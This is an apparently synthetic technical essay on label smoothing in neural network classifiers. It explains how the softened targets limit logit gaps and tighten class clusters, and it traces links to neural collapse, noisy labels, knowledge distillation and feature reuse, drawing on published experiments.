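# Label smoothing: its effect on the features neural networks learn and on training with noisy labels

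## What label smoothing changes in the training target

Label smoothing changes only the training targets of a neural network classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary training uses a hard label for each example, with probability 1 on the class named in the dataset and 0 on every other class. Label smoothing takes a share of that probability, the smoothing rate α, and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the labeled one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a dog becomes 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes.

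*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced label smoothing in one short section of a paper mostly about network design. The method is now common, and PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, includes it in its standard classification loss as an option that is off by default. Most people use it to gain a little accuracy. But the softened target has two other effects, which follow from a few lines of arithmetic. It changes the network's internal features, drawing examples of one class into a tight cluster, and it changes what happens when some of the training labels are wrong.

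### The parts of a classifier

An image passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers fed into the last layer are called the penultimate features, and Szegedy and colleagues' network has 2,048 of them. The last layer has one weight vector of the same length for each class, called the class template. To compute the score, or logit, of class k, the network multiplies the features x by the template w_k entry by entry and adds up the products, so z_k = x · w_k. Most networks also add a constant for each class.

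Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give a geometric reading of the logit. The squared distance between features and template is

‖x − w_k‖² = x · x − 2 x · w_k + w_k · w_k.

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually differs little between classes, so a high logit means roughly that the features lie close to that class's template.

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. If one class's logit is larger than another's by g, the first class is e^g times as probable as the second.

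Training needs a number for how bad a prediction is, and for classifiers that number is usually the cross-entropy between the target probabilities q_k and the predicted ones:

L = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k.

The cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k q_k ln p_k, reduces to −ln p_y for a hard label, where y is the labelled class. Since ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ_j exp(z_j) and the targets sum to 1, the loss also equals −Σ_k q_k z_k + ln Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent therefore lowers a logit when its class's predicted probability is above the target, raises it when it is below, and stops only when the two are equal for every class.

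### The best gap becomes finite

A network's prediction can never exactly match a hard label, because reaching p_y = 1 would take an infinitely large gap between the labelled logit and the rest. A network that already classifies an example correctly can therefore always lower its loss by widening the gap. Szegedy and colleagues argued that a network that puts full probability on every training label may overfit, and that large gaps combined with a gradient that never exceeds 1 make the network slow to adapt. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) described a related problem in speech recognition in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*. Once a prediction is good, p_k − q_k is close to zero and almost no training signal reaches the earlier layers.

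Label smoothing replaces the hard label with

q_k = (1 − α) × [1 if k is the labelled class, otherwise 0] + α/K.

Label smoothing gives every class a target above zero, so finite logits can match all the targets exactly. With K = 10 and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each other class, so the labelled class's logit must exceed each of the others by ln 91, about 4.5. In general, the gap is ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, α = 0.1 gives each wrong class a target of only 0.0001, which widens the gap to ln 9,001, about 9.1.

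The table follows the ten-class dog example as the gap grows, with the nine other logits equal to one another.

| Gap | Predicted probability of "dog" | Loss with hard label | Loss with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.51 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |

As the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows, the hard-label loss keeps falling, but the smoothed loss reaches a minimum of 0.50 at a gap of 4.51 and rises to nearly twice that by a gap of 10. The minimum is above zero because the loss equals the entropy of the smoothed target when the prediction matches it exactly. The raw training losses of smoothed and unsmoothed networks are therefore not comparable.

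Some papers spread α over only the K − 1 other classes, as *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) does. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, this convention gives targets of 0.90 and 0.011 and an optimal logit gap of ln 81, about 4.4. The two versions are practically identical for 1,000 classes, but for two classes the effective smoothing rate differs by a factor of two, which matters when comparing the "best α" from different papers.

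This analysis covers one example whose logits can vary freely, whereas a real network has to fit all its examples with the same weights. The theoretical gap is still a good guide. *Bag of Tricks* compared two copies of ResNet-50-D, a slightly modified version of a common image network, one trained with smoothing and one without. It measured the gap between the highest logit and the average of the rest on ImageNet validation images. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the predicted 9.1 and had fewer extreme values.

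Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training on hard labels makes the weights, and therefore the logits, grow without limit. A penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing, gives every example the same finite best value. A single weight vector usually cannot give all the examples that value, so training finds the weights that cluster them as closely around it as possible. Their simulations used a quadratic penalty instead of label smoothing's, but the argument requires only that the penalty be convex and symmetric.

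### Two ways to rewrite the loss

Cross-entropy is linear in the target: the loss on a mixture of two targets is the same mixture of the two losses. The smoothed target mixes the hard label with the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K. So

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × (hard-label loss) + α × (cross-entropy between u and p).

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the label smoothing loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one with the hard label and one with the uniform distribution u. The second equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from u to the prediction p, which measures how far p is from uniform, plus the constant ln K, where K is the number of classes. Label smoothing is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on predictions far from uniform. At α = 0.1, this penalty has one ninth of the weight of the hard-label loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) pointed out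 in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that measuring the divergence from p to u instead gives another known method, which penalizes confident predictions directly.

The other form works on the logits. Write S for ln Σ_j exp(z_j) and z̄ for the average of the K logits. The hard-label loss is S − z_y, and the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution is S − z̄. Putting them into the first form gives

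(1 − α)(S − z_y) + α(S − z̄) = (S − z_y) + α(z_y − z̄),

that is,

smoothed loss = hard-label loss + α × (labelled logit − average logit).

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *MaxSup* and build their analysis on it. The extra term pushes the labelled logit down with a force of α(1 − 1/K) and every other logit up with a force of α/K. These forces, 0.09 and 0.01 in the ten-class example, stay the same however confident the network is. The hard-label loss pushes the labelled logit up with a force of 1 − p_y, which shrinks as confidence grows. The two forces on the labelled logit balance when 1 − p_y = 0.09, so p_y equals the smoothed target of 0.91.

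The extra term pushes down the logit of the labelled class, even if the network currently ranks another class higher or the label is wrong.

### Origin and gains in accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues tested label smoothing on Inception-v2, their new image network, with K = 1,000 and α = 0.1. They report an improvement of about 0.2 percentage points in the text, while in their results table the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, falls from 23.1% to 22.8%. The next change in the table, a redesign of the first convolutional layer, lowered the error from 22.8% to 21.6%. The *Bag of Tricks* experiments found gains of similar size three years later, with accuracy rising from 77.91% to 78.31% for ResNet-50-D and from 72.83% to 72.93% for MobileNet, a much smaller network.

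In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer architecture, label smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the English–German BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8 on the development set. Perplexity got worse, rising from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next piece of text, and smoothing trains the model to hold some of that probability back.

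In early speech recognition experiments, Chorowski and Jaitly cut the word error rate on the Wall Street Journal test set from 14.2% to 10.6%, and from 8.9% to 6.7% with a separate language model. People often cite these figures as results for label smoothing, and Müller and colleagues list the second pair in their survey of its benefits. But neither experiment spread the probability evenly. One distributed it according to how often each character occurs, and the other gave the spare probability to neighbouring characters in the transcript. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, a 2025 survey, still presents smoothing as an effective remedy for over-confident speech models and includes the neighbour version among its examples.

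Pereyra and colleagues tested uniform label smoothing on six benchmarks. On TIMIT, a small speech dataset, the phoneme error rate fell from 23.2% to 21.6%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, error fell from 7.04% to 6.89%. In translation, smoothing raised the BLEU score from 21.24 to 22.42 for a network without dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off units during training. For a network with dropout, it added about a tenth of a point. The best smoothing rate in their searches was mostly 0.1, though it was 0.2 on TIMIT.

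Zhou and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for judging the gain under current training methods, partly because they were promoting a rival method and had no reason to overstate the benefit of this one. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.41% to 76.91%, with a spread of about 0.1 between runs and a smoothing rate that increased during training. Under a shorter recipe the gain was 0.2 points, from 76.44% to 76.65%, and MobileNetV2 gained nothing. DeiT-Small, a Transformer for images, gained far more, from 74.39% to 76.08%, but Zhou and colleagues had turned off the image-mixing augmentations that normally regularize it. Taken with the dropout result, this suggests that smoothing helps most where little else limits overfitting. Half a point is a fair gain to expect for a standard image network. An epoch took 3 minutes 52 seconds with smoothing and 3 minutes 51 seconds without,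 so it adds essentially no computing time.

### Spurious features and wrong labels

Those gains come from benchmarks whose test images resemble the training images and whose labels are mostly right. Either condition can fail.

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not where people later use the model. Suppose nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass. A network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Neither hard nor smoothed labels specify whether the network should use the grass or the cow's appearance. Smoothing does change how much the network gains by adding a second cue to one that already works, because once the logit gap between the labelled class and the others passes the value that minimizes the loss, more evidence for the labelled class raises the loss.

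Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, such as a photograph of a fox labeled "dog". In the simplest model, symmetric noise, each label has probability ρ, the noise rate, of being replaced by one drawn uniformly at random from all K classes. With ten classes and ρ = 0.2, 18% of the labels are wrong on average, because one in ten replacements picks the correct class.

Szegedy and colleagues described their smoothed target as the distribution of a label that is replaced, with probability α, by a random draw. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the average hard-label loss over such draws equals the smoothed loss at the same rate. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) start from this equivalence in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* They connect smoothing with loss correction, a family of methods that adjust the training loss to undo the effect of noisy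 labels, even though the equivalence makes smoothing seem a poor choice for a dataset that is already noisy. In practice, smoothing averages over all possible draws at every training step, whereas a mislabelled example has the same wrong label each time the network sees it, so the network can memorize that label.

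## How label smoothing packs each class into a tight cluster

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss on a training example is lowest when the labelled logit exceeds every other logit by about 4.5. Each logit is a product of the features and a class template, so this condition also restricts where the features can lie. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton derived and illustrated this restriction in 2019. Later researchers, most of them studying a phenomenon called neural collapse, added measurements and theorems.

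### From equal gaps to equal distances

By the distance formula given earlier, the features' squared distances to the template of the labelled class y and to that of another class j are related by

‖x − w_j‖² − ‖x − w_y‖² = 2(z_y − z_j),

provided the two templates have the same length. If the gap z_y − z_j is 4.5 for every wrong class, the right-hand side is 9 for every wrong class. The features of a dog photograph then lie closer to the "dog" template than to any other, and equally far from the other nine. A dog that could pass for a cat has to end up as far from "cat" as from "truck".

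With three classes, an example of class 1 has the best gap g when x · (w_1 − w_2) = g and x · (w_1 − w_3) = g. In the plane through the three templates, each equation describes a straight line, and the two lines cross at one point. Every class 1 example that satisfies both equations therefore projects onto that point, however different the photographs are. With K classes, K − 1 equations fix the features along K − 1 directions. In a network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 penultimate features, 999 directions are fixed, and the features can vary along the other 1,049 without changing the prediction.

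Hard labels impose no comparable condition. If the "cat" logit is 10 below the "dog" logit and all the others are 20 below, the hard-label loss is about 0.00005, and lowering "cat" to match the others barely reduces it. With smoothing, training would push all nine wrong logits back up, because their probabilities are below the target of 0.01.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, make the same point about the loss. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91. The hard-label loss is 0.09 however the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. The smoothed loss is 0.50 if each wrong class gets 0.01, and 0.54 if one wrong class gets 0.05 and the other eight get 0.005 each. For any given probability on the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when the wrong classes share the rest equally.

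Hard labels also push the network towards equal wrong logits, but this push weakens as the network grows confident, whereas label smoothing maintains it. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, proved that for any fixed length of the logit vector, the hard-label loss is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal.

### Three classes on a plane

Müller and colleagues tested the argument with a simple visualization. They picked three classes, found the plane through the three templates, and projected the penultimate features of examples from those classes onto it. They did this with both training and validation images, for networks trained on hard labels and networks trained with α = 0.1.

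The first network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, and the classes were "airplane", "automobile" and "bird". With hard labels, the examples formed three recognizable but broad clusters. With smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The same happened with "beaver", "dolphin" and "otter" in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The projections also reached much larger values in the hard-label ResNet-56 than in the smoothed one, as expected if nothing limits the logit gap.

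On ImageNet, Müller and colleagues first plotted an Inception-v4 network's features for three unrelated classes (tench, which is a fish, meerkat and cleaver) and saw the usual triangle. They then plotted two classes that are hard to tell apart, toy poodle and miniature poodle, along with the tench. With hard labels, the two poodle clusters lay close together, each spread about equally in all directions. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc. The network cannot reliably separate the two breeds, so their features do not gather at two points. But it can tell a poodle from a fish, and smoothing holds every poodle at about the same distance from the tench template. Points at a fixed distance from one point lie on a circle, which explains the arc. With hard labels, some poodles were more tench-like than others. Smoothing removes most of that variation, and the lost information matters when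 the features are reused for something else.

The change in geometry did not reliably bring higher accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Hard labels | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 86.8% ± 0.2 | 86.7% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 72.1% ± 0.3 | 72.7% ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 80.9% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing visibly tightened the clusters, but any change in accuracy was within the variation between runs. Tight clusters alone are therefore poor evidence that smoothing has helped a classifier.

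The clusters were also tightest on the images the network had trained on. One CIFAR-100 class formed a very compact cluster in training, but its validation examples stretched towards the centre of the triangle, where the network is less confident. Müller and colleagues took this to explain how such a network can still express different degrees of confidence. In simulations by Beck and colleagues, the logits also clustered more loosely on test data than on training data, which they attribute to the classifier fitting noise specific to its training sample.

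These pictures show the features only in the plane through the templates. That plane contains exactly the directions that the logits depend on, so the distance argument predicts tightening there. The features could remain spread out in every other direction and the pictures would look the same.

Smoothing also tightens clusters in measurements that do not depend on a choice of three classes. Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered the within-class variation of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images (about 15%) and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images (about 23%). These reductions are substantial, but they leave the classes far from collapsing to single points. With smoothing, variation was slightly lower on validation images than on training images, which does not match the looser validation clusters seen when a few classes are plotted in a plane. Both results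 could be right, because Zhou and colleagues averaged over the dataset instead. *Label Smoothing++* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, compares ordinary smoothing with hard labels on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Smoothing gave compact clusters with centres about equally far apart, while hard labels gave more dispersed clusters with unevenly spaced centres.

### Neural collapse

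Tight, evenly spaced clusters are not unique to label smoothing. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported that image classifiers trained on hard labels drift towards the same arrangement if training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly. They named the phenomenon neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The features of all the training examples in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
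- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, which makes them the corners of a regular simplex.
- The class templates line up with the class means.
- The network's decision reduces to choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

In a regular simplex, every corner is equally far from every other. It is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

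The triangles in the 2019 pictures show neural collapse with only three classes plotted. Training with hard labels eventually leads to the same collapse, so the question is how smoothing changes its speed, completeness or scale.

### The unconstrained features model

A real network is too complicated to solve exactly, so most of the theory uses a much simpler model. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed ignoring the images and all the layers before the last. In their unconstrained features model, training adjusts the features of each training example directly, together with the templates. The justification is that a network with far more weights than training examples can give those examples almost any features.

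Mixon and colleagues observed neural collapse when they ran gradient descent on a tiny case with three classes, three examples per class and 15 features per example. They used squared error as the loss and started from values close to zero. They also showed why this happens. Early in training, the features and templates grow mainly along a particular subspace. A path that starts in this subspace stays there and, unless the starting templates are degenerate, ends in full collapse.

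Later versions add a penalty on the squared size of the features and templates, as a stand-in for weight decay. The penalty makes it easy to prove that each class shrinks to a point. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) gives the argument for squared error. Suppose the features of every example in a class are replaced by their average. The loss is convex, so its value at the average is no greater than its average value over the examples. The penalty on the features strictly falls, unless the examples already had identical features. The best solution must therefore give every example in a class the same features. The penalty also removes any feature component that doesn't affect the logits, because such a component increases the penalty without reducing the loss.

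This proof holds for any label encoding, including hard and smoothed labels, as long as all examples of a class share the same target. Massion and colleagues conjecture that smoothed labels also produce a regular simplex under squared error, but there is no proof yet. For cross-entropy, the loss normally used with label smoothing, the 2022 paper *Are All Losses Created Equal* had already proved that every optimal solution has the full collapsed shape, with either hard or smoothed labels.

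### Smoothing against hard labels in the model

Guo and colleagues went a step further and solved the cross-entropy version exactly. They assumed that every class has the same number of training examples and that there are at least as many features as classes. Let N be the number of training examples, and let λ_W and λ_H be the weights of the penalties on the templates and the features. The two penalties enter the solution only through one combined number, s = √(KN) × √(λ_W λ_H), apart from a factor that divides the scale between features and templates. Rewritten in terms of the logit gap, their result is

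gap = ln(1 + K(1 − α − s)/(α + s)),

as long as α + s is below 1. When α + s reaches 1, the best features and templates are all zero and the network learns nothing.

With s = 0 this is the earlier formula for a single example with free logits. The general formula has α + s where the earlier one had α, so at the model's optimum smoothing has the same effect as a stronger penalty, a point Guo and colleagues do not dwell on. A network with hard labels and somewhat larger λ_W and λ_H would have exactly the same features and templates as one with smoothing. Both solutions are completely collapsed and differ from the hard-label solution with the original penalties only in being smaller. The optimum therefore cannot explain why a smoothed network has tighter clusters relative to the distance between them, and the explanation has to come from how training approaches the optimum.

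Guo and colleagues studied how label smoothing changes the condition number of the loss, which is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest near a minimum. When this ratio is large, a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress along the shallow ones. They computed the curvature with respect to the features while holding the templates fixed, then with respect to the templates while holding the features fixed, ignoring directions with no curvature. Both calculations gave a condition number equal to the number of classes, K, times the predicted probability of the labelled class. Smoothing lowers that probability, so it always lowers the condition number.

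The direction of the improvement is more impressive than its size. The table shows the formulas' values for ten classes and a combined penalty of s = 0.01, chosen for illustration.

| α | Logit gap | Probability of labelled class | Condition number | Shallowest curvature, relative to hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.991 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.1 | 0.946 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.901 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
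| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.541 | 5.4 | 17.5 |

At α = 0.05, the rate Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments, the condition number drops by less than 5%, which could account for only a small gain in speed. The last column, which follows from their formulas for the individual curvatures, seems to offer a better explanation. With hard labels the bowl is very shallow in every direction, because the wrong classes have almost no probability left and the gradients nearly vanish. Smoothing makes the shallowest directions more than four times as curved. People usually train smoothed and unsmoothed networks with the same learning rate, and the weights then reach the bottom of a more curved bowl sooner. Like the condition number, this explanation applies only near the optimum.

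### What happened in real networks

Guo and colleagues also trained real networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, another small image dataset. They trained for 800 epochs, far longer than usual, to give collapse time to develop, and used no data augmentation. They measured the first part of collapse by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between class means. Smaller features alone don't lower this ratio, which matters because smoothing shrinks the features. They also measured how far the products of templates and class means are from the pattern a regular simplex would give, and how well the templates line up with the class means.

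With label smoothing at α = 0.05, the within-class ratio and the distance from the simplex both fell faster than with hard labels and ended lower on all three datasets. Templates aligned well with class means in both cases, with little difference between the two. Training and test error also fell faster with smoothing, and the final test error was lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Guo and colleagues recorded both measures every ten epochs and plotted one against the other. At the same level of within-class variation, the smoothed networks were closer to a regular simplex. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where smoothing pushes the wrong logits towards equality and hard labels barely do. Guo and colleagues suggest that smoothed networks generalize better because their classes are arranged more evenly, and that shrinking the clusters too far is a form of overfitting. That is a reasonable guess,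 but their experiments do not separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the shrinkage. The guess also fits poorly with the CIFAR-10 result of Müller and colleagues, where the classes formed a regular triangle but accuracy did not improve.

When Guo and colleagues varied the smoothing rate α between 0 and 1, both collapse measures and the test error followed U-shaped curves, with the strongest collapse at middle values. But the results changed surprisingly little for α between 0.02 and 0.8. The class means and templates became shorter as α grew, as the exact solution predicts. Near α = 1 the targets are almost uniform, so the network can learn little from them, and noise dominates what remains of the features.

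### What the model leaves out

The unconstrained features model does not include the input data, so two nearly identical photographs with different labels are as easy to separate as photographs of a dog and a truck. This is why the model cannot reproduce the arc of poodles. It also defines features only for the training examples, so, as Mixon and colleagues pointed out in the original paper, it cannot generalize to a test set. The model therefore cannot explain the looser clusters on CIFAR-100 validation images.

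The model also leaves out the layers that produce the features. *Memorization-Dilation* (2022) partly makes up for this by limiting how flexibly the network can place features and requiring them to be non-negative, as they are in many networks. It proves that smoothing has advantages in that setting. More recent theory keeps the actual layers. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a three-layer network trained on real inputs with squared error. They proved that whenever both the loss and its gradient are small, the features of each class are close to a single point, and that for well-separated classes this can occur together with a test loss near zero. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to widely used architectures. According to the summary of this result in *CÆNL*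 (2026), the collapse is approximate, holds for particular regularized versions of these networks, and becomes more exact with depth. The same summary mentions an exception in deeper versions of the unconstrained model, where solutions that use fewer dimensions can do better than the regular simplex.

These results concern the best solutions or the region around good ones, not whether or when a network reaches them. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes the transition that sets off collapse as still poorly understood. The unconstrained model also ignores the choice of optimizer, a factor named in the title of another 2026 paper, *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*.

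The step from logits to features needs an extra assumption. Beggas points out that two networks can produce identical logits even if the angles between their features differ, because different templates can compensate. Equal logit gaps imply a regular simplex of features only if training also keeps the features and templates as small as possible and balanced in size, as the two penalties do in the model. The distance argument avoids this problem by measuring the features' distances to the templates, but it also needs templates of equal length and is not enough to show that the class means are evenly spaced.

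There is less evidence on how smoothing affects earlier layers. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) studied a closely related method that replaces the label with a random one with probability p, making a new draw at every training step. In one artificial task with 60 inputs, a normally trained network with one hidden layer had about 94 of its 240 hidden units active on a typical input. With p = 0.2, only about 47 were active, and test error fell from 49% to 21%. The random labels also slowed training, whereas smoothing sped it up in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Some of what Cornacchia and colleagues saw may therefore come from the randomness of the draws, which smoothing averages away.

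## What the compressed features lose

Label smoothing keeps the features of all examples in a class close to one point and about equally far from the other classes. This does little harm when the network is used only to predict the right class, but it matters more for other uses, such as training a second network on its outputs or reusing its features for new classes.

### Training a student on a smoothed teacher

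Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the output probabilities of another, usually larger network, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015 with an example from handwritten digits. A network may give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, so this 2 resembles a 3 more than a 7, which is information the label doesn't contain.

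A teacher network might give an image of a "2" a probability of about 10⁻⁶ of being a "3" and 10⁻⁹ of being a "7". Probabilities that small barely affect the student network's loss, so distillation often divides both networks' logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 3, the ratio of each wrong class's probability to that of "2" becomes its cube root, so "3" gets about 0.01 and "7" about 0.001, which is enough to influence the student. But a teacher that fits smoothed targets exactly gives every wrong class the same probability, and these probabilities stay equal at any temperature.

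Müller and colleagues observed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a teacher with 1,200 units per layer and distilled it into a student with 800.

| Teacher training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The student trained by the more accurate teacher was less accurate than the other student, but their error counts differ by only 17 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. The comparison also replaces dropout with label smoothing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

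In their more informative CIFAR-10 experiment, they distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet that trained only on the teacher's outputs, not the true labels. Smoothing improved the teacher for rates up to 0.6. Students of hard-label teachers, distilled at temperatures from 1 to 16, all beat AlexNets trained directly on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of smoothed teachers, distilled at T = 1, did no better than those AlexNets and sometimes did worse.

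To measure the lost information, Müller and colleagues took 300 airplane images and 300 dog images from the training set and computed the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits for each. They then estimated the mutual information between this difference and the image's identity, which measures how well the difference identifies the image among the 600. Random crops and flips supplied the noise, so two images count as different only if their values differ by more than this noise would cause. The maximum is ln 600, about 6.4. The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then slowly fell, especially with smoothing, until it stayed slightly above ln 2, about 0.69. It would equal ln 2 if all the images collapsed to two points, one per class, in which case the teacher's output would convey only the label.

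The estimate uses five random versions of each image and a Gaussian approximation, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact level. It also covers only the airplane–dog direction, so it does not measure how much each dog resembles a cat, which is the sort of information a student network would use.

### The dispute over temperature

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They agreed that smoothing removes information but argued that a student network hardly needs most of it. Poodles and tench are easy to tell apart, so it matters little how much a given poodle resembles a tench. Similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, are harder to separate, and in the paper's plots smoothing moved the centres of those two clusters further apart.

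One study trained students only on the outputs of ResNet-50 teachers, at a temperature of 1. On ImageNet, the teachers trained with hard and smoothed labels were almost equally accurate (76.06% and 76.13%), but the smoothed teacher produced better students. Its ResNet-18 student reached 71.82%, against 71.43% for the hard-label teacher's, and its ResNet-50 student reached 77.05%, against 76.33%. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the smoothed teacher's students were 1.3 and 1.4 points more accurate. That teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate than the hard-label one, so its higher accuracy may explain the gain.

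Shen and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities vary within each class. Smoothing lowered this variance from 0.322 to 0.311 in a ResNet-50 and left it almost unchanged in a ResNet-18. On a hard dataset, smoothing therefore erases far less information than the idealized argument suggests, because the networks cannot fit the smoothed targets exactly and their errors still reflect some of the similarity between classes.

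Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to the temperature. With a smoothed teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.62% at T = 1 to 68.43% at T = 2 and 66.57% at T = 3. With a hard-label teacher it fell much less, from 71.55% to 71.35% and 69.57%. They attribute the drop to what they call systematic diffusion. Given an image of a standard poodle, a smoothed teacher still assigns slightly more probability to miniature and toy poodle than to the other wrong classes. A higher temperature magnifies these probabilities relative to the correct one and draws the student's poodle clusters back together, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues found. Measurements of the distances between class centres in the students mostly agree with this account.

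Another possible cause is that raising the temperature T moves most of the teacher's probability to the wrong classes. On ImageNet with α = 0.1, a teacher that fits its targets exactly has a logit gap of 9.1. At T = 2 the gap is halved, and each wrong class has about 1% of the correct class's probability. Because there are 999 wrong classes, the correct class gets only 9% of the total, and at T = 3 it gets 2%. The student can still match these outputs, because its own logits are also divided by T, but most of its loss concerns wrong classes that smoothing has made nearly indistinguishable. Real teachers fit their targets less exactly, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

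Temperature explains the MNIST result well. In that experiment, the student matched the teacher's logits with a squared loss, which Müller and colleagues note is equivalent to a high temperature. Temperature does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, where the smoothed teachers were used at T = 1. The papers differ there because Müller and colleagues tuned the temperature for hard-label teachers, whereas Chandrasegaran and colleagues mostly compare the two teachers at the same temperature. Their results also allow a comparison with each teacher at its best temperature among 1, 2, 3 and 64.

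| Student and dataset | Best with hard-label teacher | Best with smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.55% (T = 1) | 71.62% (T = 1) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.50% (T = 1) | 77.04% (T = 1) |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 80.81% (T = 2) | 80.95% (T = 1) |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 82.90% (T = 1) | 83.74% (T = 1) |
| MobileNetV2, CUB | 81.90% (T = 2) | 81.73% (T = 1) |

The ResNet-50 students gain half a point or more from a smoothed teacher, while the smaller students do about equally well with either teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues' advice to distil smoothed teachers at T = 1 is sound, but the large losses occur mainly in small students. The ResNet-50 student on ImageNet did slightly better with the smoothed teacher even at T = 3. In English–German translation, students of the smoothed teacher also did slightly better at T = 1, 2 and 3, although every student got worse as the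 temperature rose.

Later work supports the claim that a teacher provides more than softened labels. In image classification, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports similar gains from smoothing and distillation on a full dataset, but only distillation kept its advantage when the training set shrank. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) replaced the teacher's outputs with a uniform distribution. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of real distillation, but the students no longer made the same mistakes as the teacher. A student can therefore do well without resembling its teacher or having the information that smoothing erases. In language-model pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that the measured benefit of distillation is largest on hard tokens, while the benefit of smoothing, calculated from a formula, is largest on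 easily predicted ones.

### Reusing the features for new classes

Transfer learning takes a network trained on one task and uses it for another. The method that needs the least compute is a linear probe, which freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on its penultimate features. A probe can only use distinctions that the features still contain, so if smoothing has discarded the differences between two cars because ImageNet gives both the same label, the probe cannot recover those differences.

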